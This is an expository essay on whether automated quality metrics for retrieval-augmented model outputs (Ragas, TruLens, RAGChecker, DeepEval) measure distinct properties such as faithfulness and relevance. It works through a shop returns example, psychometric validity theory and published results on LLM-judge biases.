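# Construct Validity of Automated Quality Metrics for Grounded Model Outputs

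## Grounded answers, their quality scores and the question of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its users take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. The same problem now arises with software that scores the writing of language models. Many of these models produce grounded outputs, which are answers that the model should base on documents supplied with the question, such as a company's policies, scientific papers or web search results. Developers can seldom pay people to read every such answer, so they run automatic metrics that give separate scores for qualities such as faithfulness and relevance.

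Scores with different names do not necessarily measure different things. This matters because a team that sees its faithfulness score fall will usually work on the model that writes the answers, which is the wrong part to fix if the score fell for some other reason.

### From question to answer

Most grounded outputs come from retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software cuts the documents into short passages, called chunks, and computes an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, a search component called the retriever computes the question's embedding and selects the chunks with the closest embeddings. In many systems, a second model called a reranker then takes the question and each selected chunk together as input and reorders the selection. A language model receives the question and the top few chunks, called the context,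 in one prompt and writes the answer.

Each of these steps can go wrong. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built such a system and sorted its errors by the stage that caused them. In one case, a chunk boundary cut off the sentence about a travel company's new online booking platform, and the model replied that the documents did not specify the platform. In another, the retriever found the chunk with a defendant's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the model, which then named the wrong defendant as having the longer term. In a third, the model stated that a hospital patient had a history of Parkinson's disease, which appeared nowhere in the context.

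The system gave wrong answers to 832 of 3,108 English questions from DragonBall, a test set covering finance, law and medicine. An automatic classifier attributed 33% of these errors to generation, 31% to retrieval, 29% to chunking and 7% to reranking. These shares are rough because the classifier and human annotators agreed on the responsible stage only 57.8% of the time. Outright fabrication, the failure people most associate with language models, accounted for only 34 of the 832 errors.

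A model can also ignore the context and answer from what it learned in training. In their review of 63 papers, *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025) point out that this undermines tests built on well-known public data, because the model has often seen the material already. An answer from memory may well be correct without being grounded in the context.

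### One answer, five properties

Take a shop whose website answers customers in this way. A customer asks how long a buyer has to return opened software, and who approves exceptions. The retriever supplies five sentences:

1. Customers may return opened software within 14 days.
2. Customers may return unopened goods within 30 days.
3. Every return requires a receipt.
4. Standard shipping takes three to five working days.
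5. Orders over $50 ship free.

The model answers with the three return rules and adds that the store manager approves exceptions. That makes four claims, where a claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own. All four are true, but the fourth doesn't appear in the context. The model may have picked it up in training or guessed.

| Property | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
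| Faithfulness (also groundedness) | The answer's claims with the context | The context supports three claims of the four |
| Correctness | The answer with the facts, or with a reference answer | All four claims are true |
| Context relevance | The context with the question | One sentence answers half the question, two concern shipping, none names who approves exceptions |
| Answer relevance | The answer with the question | The answer covers both halves and adds two rules nobody asked for |
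| Attribution | A cited passage with the statement that cites it | A citation to the returns policy after the fourth claim would fail |

The answer is therefore fully correct but not fully faithful. The reverse also happens. If the shop had extended the software period to 21 days last week and the retriever had found the old policy, "14 days" would be faithful but wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness in both directions, and adds that people who use these systems for factual work often care more about being able to verify a statement than about correctness alone.

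In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) tested systems on scientific questions that each came with ten documents. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking produced answers closer to the hidden reference answers than a pipeline built on the smaller Gemma-4-31B did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the answers' claims against the documents for 47 questions. On a scale where 1 means the documents support every claim, the two frontier models averaged 0.56 and 0.55, and the Gemma pipeline averaged 0.74. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the frontier models wrote largely from memory. That may be right, but they relied on a single uncalibrated judge and had asked for synthesis across passages. A judge that failed to recognise a fair synthesis would produce the same low scores.

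Attribution is narrower than faithfulness, because only the cited passage counts. If the shop's answer cited the shipping page for the 14-day rule, the claim would still be faithful, but the citation would be bad. When Michaels and Johnson showed their judge only the documents each answer cited, the score for GPT-5.5 Thinking dropped from 0.56 to 0.42. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in commercial chatbots, using conversations donated by users and fresh queries to the companies' models. The citation directly after a claim supported it 30–46% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer never cited, and upwards of 15% to 20% had no support in either place. Small models from each chatbot's maker, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, checked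 the claims and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on a sample.

The word "attribution" covers several different tasks. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) shows that researchers apply the same metrics to at least three of them: finding the passage a sentence came from, deciding whether cited evidence supports a generated sentence, and checking short edited claims against a source. A metric that does well on one task can do badly on another.

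Neither kind of relevance measures truth. If the shop's manager had not approved exceptions, the answer would be just as relevant. Context relevance does not involve the answer at all, which is why *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026), a comparison of small language models, dropped it when ranking the models. Every model had received the same passages, so the score could not be used to distinguish them.

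### Entailment checkers and LLM judges

A passage entails a claim when anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines the checking task in the usual way, in which a checker receives a document and a claim and outputs 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it does not. Claims that the document contradicts and claims that it doesn't address both get a 0, so the manager claim would score the same as a claim that the shop allows no returns. Developers train fairly small models specifically for this task. The ThinknCheck model, which has a billion parameters, writes a short rationale before its verdict. It scored 78.1% on a collection of nine datasets, with accuracy on supported and unsupported claims weighted equally, so that guessing would score 50%. One recurring error is to accept a claim because it reuses the document's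 words. For example, "Customers may return opened software within 30 days" is false even though almost all of its words appear in the shop's policy.

An LLM judge is a language model, prompted or trained to score another model's output. It can check entailment, but also other qualities. In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) prompted gpt-3.5-turbo-16k first to break an answer into short statements, and then to give a brief explanation and a yes or no verdict on whether the context supports each one. They used further prompts to the same model for the two relevance scores. A cruder method is to give the judge a definition of the quality and request a mark from 0 to 10. With either method, a developer who wants to measure something new only has to write a new prompt. *Little Brains, Big Feats* obtained correctness, faithfulness and both kinds of relevance from LLM judges, all on a scale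 from 0 to 1. But if a judge tends to mark long or confident prose generously, that tendency can affect every score it produces, whatever quality the prompt names.

### What it takes to validate a score

The standard account of the problem is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defines a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. Anxiety, for example, cannot be observed directly, so researchers infer it from signs such as sweating palms and questionnaire answers. Faithfulness is sometimes easier to observe. In the shop example, any reader can see that the context never mentions the manager. But readers will differ on whether "every return requires a receipt" supports the claim that the shop refuses refunds to people who have lost their receipts, and a score for a whole answer adds up many such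 decisions. It is therefore reasonable to treat faithfulness as a construct that scores reflect only indirectly.

An operationalisation is a procedure that turns a construct into a number, and one construct can have several. Brehme and colleagues counted seven ways of deciding whether a retrieved passage is relevant. Some researchers match the passage against labelled passages or keywords, some measure the longest run of text it shares with known evidence, and others use people or a language model to judge it. These procedures may identify different passages as relevant.

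Cronbach and Meehl held that construct validation is needed when no available criterion fully defines the quality of interest. In their example, a measure, X, correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) That correlation describes how well X predicts sweating, but more evidence is needed to claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat. If X also correlates at .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, the ambition interpretation looks weak. The anxiety interpretation rests on a whole pattern of expected relations, including relations that should be absent, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. Even with this support,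 they wrote, researchers adopt a construct without ever proving it correct.

Reliability, a weaker requirement than validity, means that a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A judge that gave the shop's answer full marks for faithfulness ten times running would be perfectly reliable and wrong each time. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a related gap. They edited scientific claims, and human annotators decided whether each edit changed how far the claim overreached its evidence. With cut-offs set to make the judges comparably steady, seven LLM judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that left the overreach unchanged, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that altered it.

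In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) named two further kinds of evidence that validity requires. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same construct agree. For example, an entailment checker and an LLM judge should both give the manager claim a low score. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. Deleting the manager claim would make the shop's answer more faithful but less relevant to the question, so a sound faithfulness metric should rise and a sound relevance metric should fall. Campbell and Fiske worried most about method variance, the part of a score that comes from the method of measurement rather than the construct being measured. They cited an old finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at .63, far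 higher than common sense would suggest. Presumably a good general impression had raised both ratings.

### Why two scores might move together

Suppose that faithfulness and answer relevance scores are correlated across a thousand answers. The properties themselves may be linked, since a poor context can lead a model both to invent claims and to stray from the question. The correlation may also come from the method, if the same judge, with the same biases, produced both scores. A third possible source is variation in the difficulty of the questions. Almost any system can say how long a buyer has to return opened software when one sentence of the policy states it, but will do poorly on both properties when a question spans four policies. The two scores could then correlate strongly across the set even if they were unrelated among answers to any single question.

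Real data seldom separate these explanations. In the ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47 on a five-point factuality scale, and claims with no support anywhere averaged 2.84. Grounding may make claims truer, but the gap could also arise because LLM judges supplied both the support labels and the factuality scores, or because well-documented subjects are easier both to cite and to get right. Difficulty alone can have a large effect. Ding and colleagues compared eight automatic scorers, from simple word overlap to trained entailment checkers, and traced 61% of the spread in their accuracy to some datasets being harder for every scorer. The scorers work so differently that a shared method is unlikely to explain this result, though it concerns their accuracy rather than the scores they gave.

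Researchers and developers have taken four positions on what the scores measure. Most evaluation software is built on the view that each metric measures a separate fault, so a low score points to the component that needs repair. Sceptics reply that the scores largely reflect a shared factor, either a general impression of quality or the habits of the judge, so several scores carry little more information than one. Others object that the metrics, even if distinct, measure the wrong properties, because they do not compute what their names describe or what users need. A fourth group holds that the test that matters is whether the scores agree with people's judgements. Brabant (2026) applied this test in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, comparing metrics from four software libraries with the scores of two human evaluators.

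## The view that each metric measures a separate fault

The case for separate scores is that each metric compares a different pair of texts. Context relevance compares the context with the question, faithfulness compares the answer with the context, and answer relevance compares the answer with the question. If the shop's retriever returns only shipping rules, the context doesn't fit the question, whatever the model writes. If the model invents a returns rule, the answer doesn't fit the context, however good the retrieval was. If the model recites the whole returns policy to someone who asked about one item, the answer may be perfectly faithful but hardly address the question. Because each fault affects a different pair, a team that tracks all three scores should know which component to repair.

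*The RAG Triad*, a page by the developers of the open-source evaluation library TruLens, gave the three scores their collective name. It describes them as checks for hallucination along each edge of the RAG architecture, and concludes that an application that scores satisfactorily on all three is free of hallucination up to the limits of its knowledge base. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, credit TruLens with the idea and say that Ragas and a similar framework, ARES, followed it. *Metrics*, an overview in the Ragas documentation, offers metrics for evaluating each component of a pipeline "in isolation".

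Software companies teach engineers to read the scores this way. Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, written for users of a tool that tunes RAG systems, gives a diagnosis for each of several score patterns. High faithfulness with low correctness means the context lacks the best answer, as with the shop's outdated returns policy. High correctness with low faithfulness means the model is drawing on its training data. High correctness with a low context score means the model is compensating for poor retrieval, which it may fail to do on other questions. Engineers could not distinguish these cases using a single quality score, so the diagnoses are useful only if the scores can vary independently.

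### How Ragas turns an answer into three numbers

Es and colleagues designed Ragas for teams that have no reference answers, so its three original scores need only the question, the context and the answer.

For faithfulness, the judge splits the answer into short statements and checks each one against the context. If S is the set of statements and V the set of supported ones, the score is

F = |V| / |S|

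where the bars denote the number of members. For the shop's answer, F = 3/4 = 0.75. To an engineer, this means that the model added something. The usual repair is a stricter prompt or a different model, and the list of verdicts shows which claim to look at.

Answer relevance works backwards. The judge sees the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then computes embeddings of these questions and of the customer's original one. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With q as the original question and qᵢ as the generated ones, the score is the average:

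AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

The idea is that a reader could reconstruct the question from a good answer. From the shop's answer, a judge might generate "How long do I have to return opened software?", "What is the returns policy?" and "Who approves exceptions to the returns policy?" If their similarities to the customer's question were 0.90, 0.78 and 0.84, the score would be 0.84. These values are invented, since real ones depend on the embedding model. A low score suggests that the answer is incomplete or padded.

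For context relevance, the judge copies out the sentences of the context that could help to answer the question, and the score is

CR = number of extracted sentences / number of sentences in the context

Only the 14-day rule helps the shop's customer, so CR = 1/5 = 0.2. An engineer would conclude that the retriever supplies too much irrelevant text, and might try smaller chunks or a better reranker. But the context also lacks information about who approves exceptions, and the score does not measure that gap. If the retriever had returned only the 14-day sentence, the score would be 1/1, even though half the question would still be unanswerable. The value of 0.2 also depends on how the judge interprets the prompt, under which it should reply "Insufficient Information" if the context cannot answer the question. A strict judge could do that here and produce a 0, while a generous one could count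 the receipt rule as helpful and produce 2/5.

### The original validation

Es and colleagues tested the scores in 2023 on WikiEval, a dataset they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which the judge's training data did not cover. ChatGPT wrote a question from the introduction of each page and answered it with that introduction as context. The researchers then created a worse version for each quality. They had ChatGPT answer without the context to get a less faithful answer, and told it to answer incompletely to get a less relevant one. They made the context less relevant by adding sentences from pages that linked to the original.

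Two annotators chose the better member of each pair. They agreed in about 95% of cases for faithfulness and context relevance, and in about 90% for answer relevance, and settled the rest by discussion. The table shows how often each automatic method preferred the same member as the annotators, with 0.50 expected from guessing.

| Method, with GPT-3.5 as the judge | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
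|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| A mark from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Direct choice between the two | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Breaking the task into steps clearly helped this judge, most of all with faithfulness. Es and colleagues attributed the lower figure for answer relevance to subtle differences between the answers. Context relevance did worst because ChatGPT often failed to pick out the crucial sentences, especially from longer contexts. The formula should have made this task easy, because the inferior context was the original plus extra sentences, so a judge that extracted the same sentences from both would always have given the longer one a lower score. ChatGPT could get a pair wrong only by extracting too many of the added sentences or missing the useful ones in the original.

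The judge was a 2023 model, and newer ones may well select sentences better. With about 50 pairs, the true rate behind the 0.70 could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. A more lasting limitation is that the test compared each score only with the human labels for its own quality, which is evidence of convergent validity. Es and colleagues did not report which answer received the higher faithfulness score when one was complete and the other incomplete. An incomplete answer can be entirely faithful, so a sound faithfulness score should not be consistently higher for either one, while a score that measured general quality would be higher for the complete answer.

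The validation of the TruLens judges has the same gap. Snowflake engineers tested them on three separate public collections: TREC-DL for context relevance, LLM-AggreFact for groundedness and HotpotQA for answer relevance. They used GPT-4o as the default model. Such tests can show that each judge measures its own target well, but not that the three scores diverge on the same answers. Snowflake also had an internal benchmark that covered all three judges, and its engineers called for public benchmarks that do the same.

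### Inside the scores

In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) modified the Ragas code to save every intermediate output, because the scores had conflicted with those of human experts and nobody could see why. They ran the metrics with Mistral-7b and GPT-3.5 on 715 test questions about mobile network standards, each supplied with one retrieved passage.

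In one case, the system was asked what a feature called CAMEL Phase 3 is a prerequisite for, and it correctly answered MSP Phase 2. The judge extracted a sentence stating exactly this from the context when scoring context relevance, but when scoring faithfulness it turned the one-sentence answer into several statements and rejected them all, giving a score of 0. In two other cases, the system replied that it had found no answer. One reply received a faithfulness score of 0 and the other a 1. The definition of faithfulness gives little guidance here, since the only claims in such a reply are about the context itself.

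Despite such cases, Roychowdhury and colleagues judged that faithfulness generally agreed with the experts' manual evaluation, but they had more serious doubts about the relevance scores. Context relevance depends heavily on the length of the passage. One correct and fully faithful answer had a context relevance of 0.018 because the useful sentence was in a long section of the standard. They concluded that it is hard to say whether higher context relevance is even better. Answer relevance depends on the embedding model. With Mistral-7b as both generator and judge, and counting only questions with correct retrieval, mean faithfulness was 0.91 under each of four embedding models, while mean answer relevance ranged from 0.55 to 0.90. Changing the embedding model could therefore lower answer relevance sharply even if the answers were no worse.

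### RAGChecker's finer division

Ru and colleagues tried to locate faults more precisely by adding a reference answer for each question. A language model extracts the claims from both the system's answer and the reference answer, then checks them against the other texts. Someone choosing between finished systems can compare them on a single score, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Developers get further scores for the retriever and the generator.

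Suppose the shop's reference answer makes two claims: a buyer has 14 days to return opened software, and the store manager approves exceptions. Each sentence of the context counts as a separate chunk, and a chunk is relevant if it supports at least one reference claim. The main scores are then as follows.

| Metric | Definition | Shop's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of answer claims that the reference supports | 2/4 |
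| Recall | Share of reference claims that the answer supports | 2/2 |
| Claim recall | Share of reference claims that the context supports | 1/2 |
| Context utilisation | Of the reference claims that the context supports, the share that the answer also supports | 1/1 |
| Faithfulness | Share of answer claims that the context supports | 3/4 |
| Relevant noise sensitivity | Share of answer claims that are missing from the reference but have support in a relevant chunk | 0/4 |
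| Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Share of answer claims that are missing from the reference but have support in an irrelevant chunk | 2/4 |
| Hallucination | Share of answer claims with support in neither the reference nor the context | 0/4 |
| Self-knowledge | Share of answer claims that the reference supports and the context does not | 1/4 |

This is a better diagnosis than the one from Ragas, and it would lead an engineer to start with the retriever. Claim recall shows that the retriever missed half of what the customer needed, which the original context relevance score could not show. The manager claim now counts as self-knowledge instead of hallucination, because the model supplied a true fact that the retriever had failed to find.

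The definitions also split recall into parts that belong to different components. For any one question,

recall = claim recall × context utilisation + share of reference claims found in the answer but not in the context

For the shop, this is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 = 1. The retriever determines claim recall, the generator largely determines context utilisation, and the last term is the model's contribution from memory. This decomposition is probably the best argument that the scores measure separate faults, because it follows from the definitions and does not depend on how the scores correlate.

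Noise sensitivity is less satisfactory because it can count true and faithful claims as errors. The rules about unopened goods and receipts both count as errors because the reference leaves them out. Ragas' *Noise Sensitivity*, which takes the metric from RAGChecker, gives an example with the same problem. An answer about an Indian insurance company says that the company contributes to the country's financial stability. The context supports this claim, but the reference doesn't mention it, so it counts as incorrect and the answer gets a noise sensitivity of 1/3. A high value may thus mean that the reference answer is short.

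Many of these scores are also computed from the same claims. Precision, faithfulness, hallucination, self-knowledge and both kinds of noise sensitivity all use the list of answer claims. Recall, claim recall and context utilisation all use the list of reference claims. If the extractor split the manager claim in two, the denominators of the first six scores would all change.

Some of the scores are even linked by arithmetic. Each claim in an answer is either supported by the context, found only in the reference, or found in neither. Faithfulness, self-knowledge and hallucination are the shares of claims in these three groups, so they must add up to 1. In the results Ru and colleagues published for eight systems, they always do, apart from rounding. Precision, hallucination and the two noise sensitivities also add up to between 98.7% and 100.1%, because precision is the share of correct claims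 and the other three divide up the incorrect ones. A developer who sees faithfulness fall and hallucination rise may take the second change as confirmation of the first, even though both come from the same verdicts.

### The same names with new definitions

The metrics in current libraries often differ from the ones that the original papers tested. Ragas' *Faithfulness* keeps the 2023 formula. DeepEval, another library, also divides the number of acceptable claims by the total, but it accepts any claim that does not contradict the context. The shop's context contains nothing about managers, so the manager claim passes and the answer scores 4/4. Confident AI, which makes DeepEval, offers an optional setting that penalises ambiguous claims. Without a penalty for unsupported claims, an answer that the model wrote entirely from memory can score 1 on DeepEval.

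For answer relevance, Ragas' *Response Relevancy* still averages cosine similarities, using three generated questions by default. In its example, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a direct and complete answer to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.917, so even an ideal answer need not score close to 1. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, a reimplementation of the Ragas metric, also sets the score to 0 if the judge flags every generation as noncommittal, so it partly detects evasive answers. DeepEval instead measures the share of the answer's statements that are relevant. The shop's customer did not ask about unopened goods or receipts, so the answer would score 2/4.

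Context relevance has changed most. In Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, the judge now rates the whole context as 0, 1 or 2 instead of extracting sentences. It does this under two differently worded prompts, and the library halves the ratings and averages them. The developers say this is more efficient and less prone to errors at sentence boundaries. If both ratings of the shop's context were 1, for "partially relevant", its score would be 0.5. DeepEval stays closer to the original ratio, dividing the number of relevant statements by the total number of statements.

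| Score for the shop's answer | Es and colleagues, 2023 | Ragas, current | DeepEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Answer relevance | Mean cosine similarity | Mean cosine similarity | 0.50 |
| Context relevance | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Ragas' *List of available metrics* recommends no single successor to the old context score, but its RAG section includes context precision and context recall. Ragas' *Context Precision* explains that the first of these depends on the order of the chunks. At each useful chunk in the ranking, the metric calculates the share of chunks up to that point that are useful, then it averages these shares. The 14-day rule came first in the shop's context, so context precision would be 1. Had the rule come last, it would be 1/5. This version needs a reference answer to decide which chunks are useful. Without one, developers can use a variant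 called context utilisation, which compares the chunks with the model's answer instead. (RAGChecker's metric of the same name measures something else, as the table of definitions above shows.) If the shop's model ignored the customer's question and wrote about delivery times, the shipping sentences would count as useful, so a fault in the answer would change the score that developers use to check retrieval.

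Ragas has not always kept the scores separate either. An early example in its code repository reports 0.817 for context precision, 0.892 for faithfulness and 0.874 for answer relevancy, along with a combined score of 0.860, their harmonic mean. A developer cannot tell from the combined score which component to fix.

### Do different inputs mean different constructs?

In practice the metrics' inputs overlap, although the argument from pairs assumes that each score depends only on its own two texts. The faithfulness prompt in Ragas includes the question as well as the answer, and the version of answer relevance that Ru and colleagues tested generated its questions from both the answer and the context. These overlaps are fairly minor, and developers could remove them.

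The model writes its answer after reading the context, so a retrieval fault can affect every later comparison. Roychowdhury and colleagues separated questions by whether the retriever had found the right passage. With GPT-3.5 as generator and judge, mean faithfulness was 0.94 after correct retrieval and 0.68 after wrong retrieval. Context relevance, which is supposed to reveal retrieval faults, was 0.18 and 0.13 respectively. Relative to each score's spread, the gap was about four times as large for faithfulness as for context relevance. With Mistral-7b and an unadapted embedding model, it was still larger for faithfulness, but less than twice as large. In these data, faithfulness was therefore a better indicator of retrieval failure than context relevance. Part of the gap may reflect question difficulty, since the retriever presumably failed more often on harder questions.

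RAGChecker's experiments avoid that problem because every system answered the same 4,162 questions. Ru and colleagues combined two retrievers with four generators, and used Llama3-70B to extract and check the claims. Replacing BM25, which matches keywords, with the embedding-based E5-Mistral raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5%. Context utilisation moved by no more than 1.4 percentage points for any generator, as it should if it measures the generator. But faithfulness, which Ru and colleagues also class as a generator metric, rose for all four, by 2.7 to 5.0 points. GPT-4's faithfulness rose from 87.9% to 92.9% without any change to GPT-4. In a smaller experiment, increasing the number of retrieved chunks from 5 to 20 also raised faithfulness, from 88.1% to 92.2%. A low faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that the generator needs repair.

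Defenders of separate scores can accept that the scores are correlated. Taller people weigh more on average, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Likewise, better retrieval may make answers more faithful without making context relevance and faithfulness the same property. On this view, the metrics measure separate faults if their scores diverge when one cause changes and the others stay fixed.

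Several results suggest that the metrics can measure separate faults. Roychowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7b on telecom questions and examined its answers when retrieval returned the wrong passages. Fine-tuning lowered mean faithfulness from 0.71 to 0.58 but raised factual correctness, an F1 score against the reference answer, from 0.24 to 0.36. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, they cannot both be measuring general quality. The fine-tuned model had evidently learned more about the subject and relied on that knowledge when the passage didn't help. Red Hat tells engineers to read this pattern as reliance on training data.

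The two scores together also identified wrong answers better than either did alone. For the original Mistral-7b, experts had marked as wrong 72% of the answers with factual correctness below 0.3 and 71% of those with faithfulness below 0.3. When both scores were below 0.3, 84% were wrong. Adding faithfulness did not help identify correct answers. Of the answers with factual correctness above 0.7, 87% were correct, and the percentage was the same among those that also had high faithfulness.

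Ru and colleagues found a similar divergence when they told the generators to be faithful, use the context fully and ignore noise. Faithfulness improved from 92.2% to 93.6% and context utilisation from 59.2% to 63.7%, but noise sensitivity got worse, rising from 35.4% to 38.1%. A model that uses more of its context also uses more of the unhelpful material in it. Ru and colleagues describe a trilemma in which developers have to decide which of the three scores matters most.

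*A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) compared five generators on 200 questions, with the same retriever throughout and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Context relevance stayed between 0.717 and 0.726, while faithfulness ranged from 0.556 to 0.859. This contrast is limited evidence that the metrics measure separate faults, because the context score was the embedding similarity between the question and the context, which the generator cannot affect. The score was also a poor guide to retrieval, averaging above 0.7 even though the right chunk was among the top three for only 28.5% of questions. Comparing faithfulness with answer relevance is more informative, since both scores depend on the answer. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest faithfulness but the lowest answer relevance, at 0.779, while Llama-SEA-LION had the lowest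 faithfulness but the second-highest answer relevance, at 0.831.

The reply about causes does not address the use of one judge for every score. The original Ragas design offers some protection, because the judge makes only narrow decisions about single statements or sentences, and an embedding model produces the final number for answer relevance. Ragas also lets developers use a small classifier trained to detect hallucinations for the checking step of faithfulness. But for the current context relevance score, the judge rates the context as a whole. The newer response groundedness score also uses an overall rating, with the same 0–2 scale for the answer's support in the context. The documentation recommends the two prompts as a way to reduce the biases of individual models, although in its examples the same model answers both. Averaging can cancel errors caused by the wording of one prompt,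 but any bias the model brings to both prompts will remain in the score.

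## The view that the scores share a common component

Sceptics suspect that this leftover bias accounts for most of what the scores measure. Suppose the shop's model gives a fully faithful answer in clumsy, misspelt English. A judge that marks down bad writing might also give low scores for faithfulness and relevance, and the team would then look for invented claims in an answer that has none.

In symbols, the score that an answer receives for quality k is

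xₖ = g + tₖ + eₖ

where tₖ depends on that quality alone, eₖ is random error, and g is a part that all the answer's scores share. If the three parts vary independently and g accounts for 80% of the variance of each score, any two scores will correlate at 0.8. The correlation does not reveal whether g comes from the judge or from the answers themselves. Campbell and Fiske's approach suggests a test, which is to have one judge score faithfulness and a different judge score relevance. If the correlation disappears, it came from the judge. If it persists, either the answers cause it or the two judges have the same habits.

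### How one influence reaches several scores

Psychologists call it halo when a rater's general impression influences their scores for particular qualities, as in the old ratings of teachers' intelligence and voices. Halo can persist even if the judge scores each quality in a separate prompt, because every prompt contains the same answer.

Scoring several criteria in one prompt also makes the scores depend on each other, because a language model generates each word from all the text before it. A low mark for correctness therefore becomes part of the input for the next mark. Developers can remove this dependence by making a separate call for each criterion, although that costs more.

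Shared claim extraction can link scores even when no general impression affects them. Suppose the shop's model had also said that refunds take two days, which neither the context nor the reference answer states. The answer would then have five claims, with a faithfulness of 3/5 and a RAGChecker precision of 2/5. If the extractor split the refund claim in two, both scores would fall, to 3/6 and 2/6, although the answer was the same. If it split the rule about unopened goods instead, faithfulness would rise to 4/6 and precision would fall to 2/6. Extraction errors can move the scores in the same direction or in opposite directions, depending on which claim they affect.

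If one model produces the scores for every metric, its general strictness affects them all. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve LLM judges mark student essays and found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points out of 1,000, or about two-thirds of a category on each of the five criteria. A team that tracks its scores over time could see them all drop after a similar change of judge, even if its own system had not changed.

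*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a related effect among 56 benchmarks, using results for 53 models. Reliance on LLM judges was a better predictor of similarity between two benchmarks' results than a shared concept was. The finding held when Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3-30B as the judge on four safety benchmarks, so the peculiarities of one judge model don't explain it. The judges may still not be the cause, since developers use them mostly for open-ended tasks, which could resemble one another for other reasons.

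A judge may also prefer answers that its own model wrote. If a test mixes these with other models' answers, and the judge slightly raises every score it gives its own, the scores will correlate across the whole set even if they are unrelated within each model's answers. High scores alone do not prove such a preference, because the answers may be good. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore uses human scores of the same answers as a reference to estimate how much a judge favours itself and related models. The original Ragas validation largely avoided this problem because ChatGPT had written both answers in each pair, so a constant bonus would have cancelled out.

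A form of self-preference also occurs in retrieval. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes pipelines in which the same mechanism reranks the passages and later grades the result. A high context relevance score then partly reflects the consistency of the mechanism's grading with its own reranking.

### Early evidence from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, looked for halo in SummEval, a public collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings for consistency, relevance, fluency and coherence. Consistency means that the article supports the summary, which is equivalent to faithfulness. Relevance means that the summary selects the important content. This differs from both kinds of relevance in RAG because there is no question or retriever.

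GPT-3.5 scored one quality per prompt and wrote a short analysis before each rating. For most pairs of qualities, its scores were clearly more correlated than the human experts' ratings. Its scores for one quality also sometimes agreed better with the experts' ratings of a different quality than with their ratings of the same one. In its analyses, GPT-3.5 discussed other qualities when the prompt asked only about fluency, which may explain these results.

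GPT-4 agreed with the experts better overall, as these correlations show:

| Quality | GPT-3.5 and experts | GPT-4 and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Coherence | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Yet Hu and colleagues judged that GPT-4 confused the qualities more than GPT-3.5 did. The two results are compatible because the experts' own ratings of the four qualities are correlated. A judge that captures what the ratings have in common will agree with all four, even if it hardly distinguishes between the qualities. Agreement with people on each score is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure separate qualities.

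Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment, because correlations cannot show what caused the overlap. They took 1,000 good texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables) and damaged each one in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular quality. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The originals scored close to 5, so the largest possible drop was about 4. The table gives the average drop for five of the changes.

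| Change to the text | Grammaticality | Coherence | Faithfulness | Non-hallucination | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
| Extra details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 2.17 | 0.23 |
| An invented continuation | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
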